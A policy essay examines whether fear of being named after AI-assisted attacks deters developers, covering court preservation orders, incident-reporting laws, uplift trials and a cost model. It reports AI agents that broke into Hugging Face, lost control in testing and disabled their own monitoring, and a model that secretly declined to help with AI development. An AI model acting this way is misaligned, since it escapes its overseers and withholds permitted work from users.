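Courts can order preservation on a much larger scale. In the copyright case that the New York Times and others brought against OpenAI, the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, at first refused to make the company keep all of ChatGPT's output and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. Her order of 13 May 2025, Wang (2025), *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*, recounts that exchange and requires OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise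 have deleted. The parties agreed to end the duty to keep new logs as of 26 September, but OpenAI had to retain those it had already set aside, as described in Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

A lawsuit about newspaper articles may have preserved conversations that a criminal deleted in the summer of 2025. OpenAI says only a small legal and security team can access the preserved data, and only to meet legal obligations. A valid search warrant would presumably create such an obligation, but an investigator would have to think to request the data.

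Companies can also make their records harder to reach. Warrants from police seeking data on phones near a crime scene once made up more than a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States. Google later changed how it stored location data and could no longer comply. In *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI announced plans to encrypt ChatGPT messages so that even it could not read them. Automated systems would still look for serious misuse and could pass cases to a few human reviewers. If OpenAI carries this out, a warrant might produce only conversations that its systems had flagged before the attack.

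### Evidence in civil suits

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called *discovery*. Discovery has produced far more AI conversations than the police have asked for. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and district judge Sidney Stein upheld the order (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more output logs and parts of its president's private journal (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

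These logs would be of little use for tracing an attack. The 20 million conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, suitable for estimating how often ChatGPT reproduces articles but not for finding one person. OpenAI removed personal details and left out business and API customers. That exclusion matters because most of the hackers whose logs researchers have recovered were using coding tools, not a consumer chatbot. Only the newspapers' outside lawyers and their consultants could read the sample, and they had to keep it private.

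The victim of an attack would ask for something narrower, such as everything a certain account had sent. But before discovery begins, a US court normally dismisses a claim that has no facts behind it. The freight company could not sue Arden based only on a tidy script and then search Arden's records to find out whether it had sued the right developer. It could sue the unknown hackers and subpoena Arden as a witness, but it would still need some reason to choose Arden. In April 2026, OpenAI published rules for such civil requests, in which it promises to notify users, where it legally can, before disclosing their data (OpenAI, 2026).

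Discovery is more useful once somebody knows which model took part. The order for the president's journal shows how far into a company discovery can reach. In a suit over an attack, the victim could look for evidence that the developer knew of a weakness in its safeguards and chose not to pay to fix it. Such evidence would bear on blame more directly than the conversations. Getting it would also be slow. The Times sued in December 2023, and the court was still ordering new logs to be handed over more than two years later. If the parties settle before trial, the evidence may never become public.

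State attorneys general can demand documents without waiting for a victim to sue. Fortune (2026) reported that several states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 about the safety of ChatGPT's users, and that the company promised to respond "constructively". Such an investigation could cover many incidents at once, but the officials would decide how much to publish.

### Leaks

None of the attacks described so far is known to have become public through a leak by a developer's employee. One reason may be that only a small team usually handles a misuse case, so few people could leak it and a leaker would be easy to identify.

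California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, gives some protection to employees who raise concerns, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law mainly covers staff who work on the risk of critical incidents, and it protects reports to the authorities or within the company, but not conversations with journalists. Employees' reports to the state are exempt from public records requests, so an employee could use the protected route to tell the attorney general about an attack, and the public might still learn nothing.

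A leak might still force a developer to confirm a story. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from the largest models. After the newspaper's story about the laptop, Arden could decline to comment, but a denial it knew to be false might break the law if the attack was grave enough.

### Duties to report incidents

SB 53 also requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state. The definitions, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), exclude nearly every attack a customer is likely to carry out. Apart from theft of the model, loss of control over it and deception of its developer, the law covers only harm from a "catastrophic risk". That risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident to which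 the model materially contributed.

Biological and digital attacks then have different tests. A biological attack counts if the model gave "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing the weapon. A cyberattack counts only if the model acted with no meaningful human oversight, so a developer does not have to report an attack in which criminals closely supervised its agent. The Chinese spies who used Claude Code in 2025 chose the targets and approved the main steps, so their campaign would probably not have qualified even if it had done $1 billion of damage.

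The law also excludes risks from information that was available in a similar form elsewhere. OpenAI made the same point in its defence after the Las Vegas explosion. A developer that believed an attack relied on such information could conclude in good faith that it had nothing to report, and outsiders could not check because they would not have the attacker's conversation with the model.

Another gap is that the law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, counting later training as well as the original run. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, fell below that figure. Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes later training, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*. A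 commenter there guessed that Fable and Mythos had used more than 10^26 calculations and several versions of Opus had used fewer. If so, the models that attackers are known to have used may be largely exempt, because Anthropic has reported no cyberattacks with Fable or Mythos. California encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it. A state agency must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the threshold.

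OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face within SB 53's first year, and the law gave California no right to a report. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, called the omission a mistake (Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

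New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same definition of a critical incident as California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident from when they have good reason to believe it occurred, while California gives them 15 days from discovery. Both states allow only 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

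The European Union's threshold for reporting is much lower. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and an accompanying voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach involving the model, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A single death is enough, and the model's role can be indirect, so a customer's misuse seems to count. But a developer can report an incident only if it finds out that its model was involved, and the officials who receive the report have a duty of confidentiality.

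California and New York likewise exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Each state will publish an anonymised, combined summary of the reports every year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. After a famous disaster, readers could probably recognise the attack in the summary and learn that AI had contributed, but not whose AI it was.

New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one. A large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Because the reports are confidential, a developer has little publicity to fear from obeying, so even one worried about its brand has little reason to risk the fine instead. Confidential reporting is a sensible way to get information to the government, but it adds almost nothing to reputational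 deterrence unless an official later names the company.

### Whether a catastrophe would be fully investigated

Those who think reputation deters developers can reasonably reply that most attacks stay obscure because nobody has the time or authority to investigate them properly, and that this would change if hundreds of people died. The FBI worked for years on the anthrax letters, which killed five people. After a deadlier attack, investigators could serve warrants on every large American developer, courts would move quickly, and many employees would want to help. A developer deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe therefore could not count on its model going unidentified, as it can when someone steals a database.

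The reply holds when the police quickly have a suspect who used an ordinary account with an American company. In Las Vegas, the sheriff named ChatGPT after six days. Anthropic keeps flagged text much longer than other text, which would also help investigators, since a request for help with a biological weapon is far more likely to be flagged than a request to tidy a script. A court can order a developer to keep unflagged text too. Judge Wang stopped logs from being deleted for over four months because of a copyright dispute, and a judge is unlikely to do less after a mass killing.

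Without a suspect, investigators would have to start from a topic and look for everyone who had asked about it. Suppose that 200,000 people had asked one chatbot about the disease in the past year, most of them students, doctors and worried parents. A filter that wrongly picked out one innocent person in 1,000 would still leave 200 people to investigate. Pfefferkorn regards such broad searches as unconstitutional and wants companies to refuse them. In March 2026, shortly before the Supreme Court heard *Chatrie*, a case about similar searches of phone locations, Pfefferkorn doubted that any ruling would settle the matter for AI. After a catastrophe, a judge might well be more willing to allow such a search, or a developer might search its own records without being asked.

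Even a cooperative developer might no longer have the relevant records when investigators ask for them. If an attacker sought advice in January, avoided being flagged, deleted the chats in February and struck in June, a preservation order in June would save nothing useful. A slow outbreak could lengthen the delay, because doctors might spend weeks treating it as natural, and the police can't get a warrant until there is reason to suspect a crime.

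National borders limit these powers too. An American warrant binds OpenAI and Anthropic, but it could not compel DeepSeek to hand over records held in China. Police outside the United States often have to request an American company's data under a treaty, which can use up much of a 30-day limit. None of these powers would help if the attacker had run an open-weight model privately.

Even if investigators identified the model used in an attack, the public might not learn which it was. Prosecutors could withhold the logs for a trial, intelligence agencies could withhold them to protect sources, and court papers might omit the model's name, as they did in the Palm Springs case. Demands for an answer would be much stronger after hundreds of deaths, so it seems unlikely that officials who knew the name would keep it secret indefinitely, though they might take years to release it.

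Patient, skilled groups and states are the most likely to avoid being traced, because they can cover their tracks or run a model of their own. An amateur is more likely to use a famous chatbot under a real name and leave the conversations on a phone. An amateur would also have needed the most help, so the developer would find it hardest to argue that its model made no difference. Fear of a full investigation therefore gives developers the most reason to pay for safeguards that stop beginners from doing what only experts could do before.

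## What being named has cost developers

After the Las Vegas sheriff named ChatGPT, OpenAI did not deny that the attacker had used it. TechSpot reported that OpenAI defended itself by saying ChatGPT had given "information already publicly available on the internet" along with warnings. If a developer can persuade people that its model made no difference to an attack, they have little reason to blame the developer, even if they are certain the attacker used its model.

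### How much the model added

The questions that the police published support OpenAI's defence. According to Fortune (2025), the attacker asked about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A search engine could have helped with all of these. However, a commentary in Fortune (2025) pointed out that the public knew his questions but not ChatGPT's answers, and that a chatbot makes public information easier to get. A beginner can take weeks to find and understand information that is already on the internet. To learn whether a model saves that effort, researchers have to compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet.

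Nobody has made that comparison for the Aur0ra ransomware group, which used Claude through Cursor's coding agent. Eyal Sela of Gambit Security told Reuters that the agent "probably helps them get 30, 40, 50 percent faster", as Claims Journal reported. If time was the hackers' only limit, a speedup of that size would account for two or three of their ten victims. But Sela was guessing from the logs, and Reuters could not establish how much the agent had helped. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the hackers usually gave the agent a password or an existing route into the victim's network, and most of its commands failed at the first attempt. Some worked after several revisions, which the hackers would otherwise have had to make themselves.

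The evidence is better in biology, where researchers have run controlled trials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience, who had eight weeks to teach themselves tasks resembling the steps of producing a virus. Half had only the internet. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The staff judging the results did not know who had used AI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

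Those figures are weak evidence that the models made no difference, though a developer accused of helping a bioterrorist would probably quote them. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a model that doubled the odds of success. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

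These ratios also matter when assigning blame. Suppose a model makes success 1.4 times as likely and never causes anyone to fail. Of every 140 people who succeeded with its help, 100 would have succeeded anyway, so 40 of them, or 29%, succeeded because of the model. A victim who had to show that an attacker probably succeeded because of the model would need a ratio above 2, unless there was other evidence about that attacker. The trial's range includes ratios above and below 2, so neither the victim nor the developer could use it to settle the question.

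*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with models of about the same age. Novices answered difficult biology questions and solved problems on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Most participants (89.6%) also reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study was smaller, with 57 participants, and involved no laboratory work. The two results are compatible if mid-2025 models were much better at explaining biology than at helping a beginner do laboratory work.

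The models' advice was also often wrong, which limits what the laboratory trial can show about newer models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the participants' conversations and notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and join them. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials as choosing correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The models made several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

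If all 60 had used the right pieces and method, and had succeeded as often as the people who did use them, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate may be too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more skilled with their hands. Better advice could therefore make a large difference, but even at the higher success rate, more than half of the beginners would have failed.

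Developers' own tests do not fill this gap. According to a review by MCNAIR, Anthropic judged before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 that the model could not replace the specialised expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. That judgement concerned what the model could add to a well-resourced team, so it leaves open how much the model could help a beginner with a weapon that others have already made. A developer that points to the 2025 trial after an attack with a 2026 model is citing evidence about a different model.

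### Anthropic after its disclosures

Security researchers criticized Anthropic's November 2025 announcement of the Chinese espionage campaign, mostly for missing evidence and exaggerated claims. The Takshashila Institution warned that disclosure was bad for business but gave no example of a customer or investor leaving Anthropic. It also asked whether Anthropic's incentives would differ if the company were publicly traded.

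Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, a month after publishing cases in which its models were misused for Russian spying and possible biological weapons research. The disclosures evidently did not stop it from trying to go public, although they may have affected what investors would pay. After the September report, experts praised the technical evidence, and some news outlets ran headlines crediting Anthropic with stopping the misuse. Most companies would expect a much harsher response after admitting that spies had used their product.

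One documented threat to Anthropic's sales in 2026 came from a safeguard, the 30-day retention rule that large customers opposed. Customers could see how that rule affected them, whereas a bank that uses Claude to write software is not obviously worse off because a hacker used it too. Other customers may have left because of the misuse without saying so, since a company that chooses a different supplier has no reason to announce why.

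It is also hard to show that the headlines improved Anthropic's safeguards. When Anthropic announced the espionage campaign, it said it had already expanded its detection and built better classifiers for malicious activity. Discovering the attack may have prompted that work, or Anthropic may have expected the news to look worse without it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. But Anthropic had also released earlier models of that class with different levels of safeguards, so the September report cannot explain the policy of varying them.

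A developer named by outsiders may have to do very little in response. After Gambit revealed that the hackers who attacked the Mexican government had used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as well as Claude, OpenAI said it had banned the accounts and valued Gambit's outreach, Claims Journal reported. In the Aur0ra case, Anthropic did not answer Reuters.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI faced more visible consequences when its own agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face was forgiving, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told The Record that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent". Government officials were less forgiving. A coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, 2026). On 24 August, Alabama announced a subpoena and accused OpenAI of a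 "complete lack of oversight" (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California opened its own investigation in September and sued on 16 November.

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The suit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public as well as endangering it. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had told the public about only 27. Prosecutors can therefore judge a developer that promotes itself as safe against its own claims.

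The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks up to $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI organisations. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total at most $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. They could be far larger if the court counted every user OpenAI had misled. The ordered changes and the loss of profits could matter more than the penalties in either case.

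OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If Pusateri is right, OpenAI is in court partly because its failure became public, while rivals with similar failures have not been sued. Bonta also used OpenAI's publications against it, including an admission in October that agents inside the company had been able to disable its monitoring. Lawyers at other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish less, although the complaint also criticizes OpenAI for the incidents it left out.

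The case is weak evidence of how much being named in a customer's attack would hurt OpenAI, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and could not argue that a criminal had deceived it. The usual question of whether a hacker could have carried out the attack without the model hardly arises either, because no human hacker was involved.

### OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI has faced far more lawsuits over a customer whose attack involved no advanced hacking or biology. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, then herself. OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit quoted in Bond (2026), *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. OpenAI closed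 the account but did not tell the police. She opened another, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

The Wall Street Journal revealed the closed account, and OpenAI then confirmed it. Some of OpenAI's safety staff had urged the company to alert the authorities, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026). *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the Canadian police confirmed OpenAI had contacted them after the attack.

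The lawsuits followed over several months. The dates below come from Bond, the Associated Press (2026), Weichel (2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*) and Moon (2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

| Date (2026) | Legal action |
|---|---|
| March | The parents of a critically wounded girl sue OpenAI. |
| April | Families of seven victims sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. |
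| 2 September | People who were present at the shooting, including students and teachers, file 30 more suits. |
| By 18 September | OpenAI has filed dozens of motions asking a US court to dismiss the victims' and families' suits. |
| By 22 September | British Columbia has sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities. |

The families' main complaint is that OpenAI knew about a dangerous person and told nobody. That could be negligent even if the shooter learned nothing from ChatGPT, so the defence that the information was already public does not answer it. The families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting, and a court would have to look more closely at what ChatGPT contributed to decide that claim.

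The evidence against OpenAI exists because its safeguards worked well enough to flag the account. A developer that never looked for violent conversations could not be accused of ignoring one, though victims might sue it for failing to look. OpenAI could have avoided the accusation by reporting the account to the police, but a low threshold for reporting would expose many harmless users to investigation, and developers have to set that threshold without knowing which flagged users will hurt anyone.

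The September suits make a more serious allegation, that OpenAI's public relations officials overruled safety staff who wanted to call the police. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that the head of the public relations team was involved in the original decision, and denied that the team had played any part. No court has decided who is right. A call to the police could have made the conversations public, so if the allegation is true, OpenAI's concern for its image made it less likely to prevent the attack.

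Altman wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to Newsday. In September, Eby also accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation with the victims (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). OpenAI will therefore have to keep answering for the shooting long after daily news coverage of it ended.

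Other families and governments were already suing over what chatbots had told people. Before the new Tumbler Ridge cases, Bond counted more than 30 lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms, most of them about ChatGPT. Florida had sued OpenAI and was conducting a criminal investigation over a shooting at Florida State University. By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users and others. No one can say how much of this legal action OpenAI would have faced without Tumbler Ridge.

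### Customers' misuse and developers' own failures

The legal consequences have depended heavily on what the developer did. California's case concerns tests OpenAI ran, and the Tumbler Ridge cases concern a warning it did not pass on. In the hacking cases, criminals used deception to get the model's help, and the developers could present themselves as victims of that deception. Lawyers can use a company's own documents to prove what it knew or promised, but proving what a model added to an attack may require a comparison nobody has made.

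This difference has other possible causes. The Tumbler Ridge attack killed children, and their families had strong reason to demand answers in public. Companies that suffer a break-in often prefer to say nothing, and none of the six Aur0ra victims that Reuters identified responded to the news agency's questions. A cyberattack that closed a hospital and killed patients might lead to lawsuits as quickly as the shooting did.

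It matters which failures developers expect to be blamed for, because the remedies differ. After Hugging Face, OpenAI had reason to isolate its tests and monitor its own agents, but those measures would not stop a criminal from using its models through a customer's stolen key. After Tumbler Ridge, it had reason to reconsider when to call the police, which could help prevent a biological attack if the attacker discussed it in a way that OpenAI's systems flagged. Some monitoring tools may be useful for all of these purposes, but a developer can spend a great deal on preventing the kind of failure that embarrassed it and still neglect other kinds.

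### When publicity changed conduct

In August 2026, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). This was a substantial concession from a company competing to release the best model and preparing to sell shares. OpenAI also adopted more isolated testing environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring.

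Publicity probably contributed to these changes, but OpenAI had other reasons to make them. It needed to fix its testing and monitoring whether or not anyone else knew they had failed. Several states had also written to it earlier that month. Publicity may mainly have sped up the response, since OpenAI had to explain to customers, officials and prospective investors what it would do next.

OpenAI also responded quickly when Hugging Face complained that safeguards had blocked its investigation, admitting the company to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to models with fewer restrictions. Publicity led OpenAI to relax a safeguard in this case, with good reason, because the refusals had slowed down the victim and not the attacker.

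After the first Tumbler Ridge suits in the United States, OpenAI said it had strengthened ChatGPT's safeguards and improved its responses to signs of distress. It also published an account of its safety policies, saying it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Whether this standard would have changed its decision in June 2025 depends on how its staff interpret "imminent". Conversations about violence eight months before an attack might still not meet it.

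Anthropic has reversed a decision even faster, though not over an attack. The system card for Claude Fable 5 disclosed that in a narrow set of cases the model would secretly avoid helping users to develop advanced AI. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic changed this within 48 hours of a massive negative reaction. Users whose requests triggered the safeguard would now see that a weaker model was answering them. This was a small concession, because Anthropic gave up only the secrecy and kept the restriction. The people complaining were also customers who could take their business elsewhere, which is leverage that victims of an attack usually lack.

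### Why sales figures can hide the damage

A developer's revenue can keep rising after an incident that cost it a lot of money. Suppose Arden, the imaginary developer, has been growing by 10% a month and expects its monthly revenue to rise from $100 million to $110 million. The newspaper then reports that hackers used Arden's model, and Arden loses 3% of its expected revenue. It still takes in $106.7 million, which is more than the month before but $3.3 million less than it expected. If the customers who left never return, the loss will exceed $39 million over a year, even with no further growth.

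Nobody outside Arden could find that loss by comparing revenue before and after the story. Monthly growth might normally vary between 5% and 15%, and a new model or a price cut could easily outweigh the loss. The story might even attract some customers by making the model look powerful. For the same reasons, a rise or fall in revenue at Anthropic or OpenAI after a disclosure would not show whether the disclosure had cost the company money.

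Comparing Arden with its rivals would help remove the effect of a general boom in AI. But if customers moved from Arden to a rival, the gap between the two companies would count the same money twice, once as Arden's loss and once as the rival's gain. If the attack frightened customers away from AI in general, both companies would lose business and the gap would understate Arden's loss. Arden could learn more by asking departing customers why they left, though it would not have to publish their answers.

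Staff departures are difficult to interpret too. An engineer might leave because of the attack, a better offer or a disagreement that began months earlier. The attack might also discourage people from applying, and a count of resignations would not include them.

A private company's valuation is a poor measure of what being named has cost it, because investors set a price only when they buy shares, and they may have agreed on it before the bad news. A public company's share price changes every day. If Arden's shares fell by 4% on the morning of the story and similar companies' shares fell by 1%, the story might account for the other three percentage points. The estimate would be less reliable if investors had heard rumours earlier, or if Arden had announced something else the same day. It would also combine lost sales with the expected cost of lawsuits and new rules. Share prices would still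 let outsiders roughly estimate how much a single piece of bad news cost a company, which they have not been able to do for Anthropic and OpenAI.

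## How much deterrence is left after each step

Outsiders have not been able to measure how much being named hurt Anthropic or OpenAI, so any estimate of reputational deterrence has to start from assumptions. A simple model makes those assumptions explicit, and readers can change any they disagree with to see how much it affects the estimate.

### From an attack to a damaged brand

Let q be the chance that an attack damages the reputation of the developer whose model the attacker used. It is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the previous step succeeded:

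q = P(investigators discover the use of AI) × P(they identify the model) × P(the public learns its name) × P(people believe it and blame the developer)

The last step combines belief with blame, because people who accept that a model took part may still think it made no difference. A safeguard pays for itself through reputation alone if:

cut in yearly risk × q × brand loss > yearly cost

Suppose Arden, the imaginary developer, is considering a safeguard that costs $100 million a year. It would cut the yearly chance of a serious attack using Arden's model by two percentage points, and Arden would lose $20 billion if the public blamed it for one. If the public were certain to blame Arden for every such attack, the safeguard would save Arden an average of $400 million a year. The table shows how much of that saving is left after each step, first for an ordinary attack and then for a catastrophe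 that the authorities investigate fully. All of these figures are invented.

| Step | Chance, ordinary attack | Saving left | Chance, catastrophe | Saving left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any step | | $400 million | | $400 million |
| Investigators discover the use of AI | 0.6 | $240 million | 0.8 | $320 million |
| They identify the model | 0.5 | $120 million | 0.8 | $256 million |
| The public learns its name | 0.7 | $84 million | 0.9 | $230 million |
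| People believe it and blame the developer | 0.5 | $42 million | 0.8 | $184 million |

In the ordinary case, every step succeeds at least half the time, yet q is 0.105. Arden would spend $100 million on the safeguard to save $42 million. The safeguard breaks even at a q of 0.25. For a fully investigated catastrophe, q is 0.46, so the safeguard is worth buying.

Perfecting any one step would not change Arden's decision in the ordinary case. If investigators always identified the model, q would double to 0.21 and the saving would be $84 million, still too little. Improving two steps could be enough, since q would rise to 0.27 if investigators identified the model 80% of the time and the public then blamed Arden 80% of the time. Better style classifiers or longer data retention might therefore add little deterrence unless people also had better evidence of how much the model contributed.

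The real q for an ordinary break-in is probably below 0.105. Judging by how few attackers' logs researchers have recovered, outsiders identify the model much less than half the time. Developers chose to announce most of the other publicly known cases.

Delay reduces the incentive further. If it took three years to identify Arden's model after a catastrophe, and Arden valued money 20% less for each year it had to wait, the expected saving would fall from $184 million to about $94 million, slightly less than the safeguard costs. The executives who decided against the safeguard might also have left by then.

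Even weak tracing leaves Arden with an incentive to buy the cheaper safeguards. When q is 0.105, cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth $21 million a year to Arden, so it should buy any safeguard that costs less than that per point. When q is 0.46, the limit rises to $92 million.

Neither limit is close to what the safeguard might be worth to everyone else. If the catastrophe would cost society $500 billion, cutting its yearly chance by two percentage points is worth $10 billion a year, about 54 times what Arden expects to save. Even with perfect tracing, the safeguard would be worth 25 times as much to society as to Arden, because Arden would lose only $20 billion of the $500 billion. Most of the gap in this example comes from the size of the brand loss, and better forensics would not close that part.

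### Rare penalties and large ones

The economist Gary Becker studied how the chance of a punishment and its size combine to deter people. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from their alternatives. If an offence brings in Y, the punishment costs f and the chance of conviction is p, then:

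expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

U measures how much the offender values an amount of money. If the offender is indifferent to risk, only the chance of conviction multiplied by the punishment (p times f) matters, so halving the chance makes no difference if the punishment doubles. An offender who dislikes risk responds more to a larger punishment, and one who likes risk responds more to a higher chance of conviction. Judges commonly believe that a higher chance of conviction deters more than a larger punishment. Becker pointed out that if they are right, offenders must on balance like risk.

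A developer that spends too little on safeguards is not usually committing a crime, but it faces the same kind of calculation. The calculation need not be precise, because Becker's approach does not assume perfect knowledge. If Arden is indifferent to risk, a larger brand loss could make up for poor tracing. At a q of 0.105, the safeguard would be worth its cost if blame cost Arden about $48 billion instead of $20 billion.

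Becker noted that English-speaking countries relied on this trade-off in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, catching few criminals but punishing them severely, which saved money on police. A government can raise a fine in the same way, but it has little control over how many customers leave a developer after an attack.

A company also cannot lose more than it is worth, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) explains that a firm that would go bankrupt after a major accident is unlikely to take as much care as society would want. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) applies the idea to a hypothetical AI company worth $800 billion. In this example, an event that would do $5 trillion of damage has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, so preventing it is worth $500 million to society. But the company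 would fail after losing about $400 billion, so preventing the event is worth only $40 million to the company.

Although the company's incentive is 12.5 times too weak, its spending on safety would be less than three times too low, because Baker assumes that each additional dollar achieves less than the one before. The company would spend $13.3 million, while the harm to society would justify spending $35.2 million. The expected harm to society would be more than ten times as high as it would be if the company spent the full $35.2 million.

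Baker's example assumes that the company would certainly bear the loss. His figures imply that every $20 million of spending cuts the remaining risk to a tenth. If the company also multiplied the loss by a q of 0.46, it would spend about $6.5 million. At a q of 0.105, the first dollar would save it only 48 cents, so it would spend nothing to protect its reputation. Poor tracing and limited losses can therefore weaken deterrence more together than either would alone.

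The prospect of ruin, however, can make one unlikely event matter more to a developer than all its ordinary incidents. Suppose Arden is also worth $800 billion and would fail after losing $400 billion. If a safeguard cut the yearly chance of a ruinous catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save Arden an average of $184 million a year at a q of 0.46. That is more than four times what Arden would save by cutting the risk of ordinary attacks by two percentage points. A developer that takes ruin seriously therefore has a strong reason to prevent a catastrophe, even if it expects to escape blame for nearly everything else. But its incentive stops growing at the point of ruin, because an attack that killed a million people would cost Arden's owners no more than one that killed just enough people to bankrupt the company.

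This argument also holds only if the catastrophe is likely enough for a safeguard to make a noticeable difference. If the same safeguard cut the yearly chance of catastrophe by only a hundredth of a percentage point, it would save $18 million, much less than it costs. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities accurately, so a developer under commercial pressure could easily persuade itself that the lower figure was right.

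Economists have long used similar reasoning to decide when lawsuits are enough and when governments should regulate safety directly. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, considers four questions: whether those responsible might never face a lawsuit, whether they could pay for all the harm, whether they know more about the risk than the authorities, and what each system costs to run. Developers who might never be sued, or who couldn't pay for all the harm, are deterred less by both lawsuits and reputation, which is a reason to regulate AI misuse. A reason against regulation is that developers usually know much more than regulators about what their models can do. A regulator could force Arden to buy an expensive safeguard that attackers easily avoid. Shavell nevertheless concludes that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment ought to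 face direct constraints.

### Whether customers punish harm to strangers

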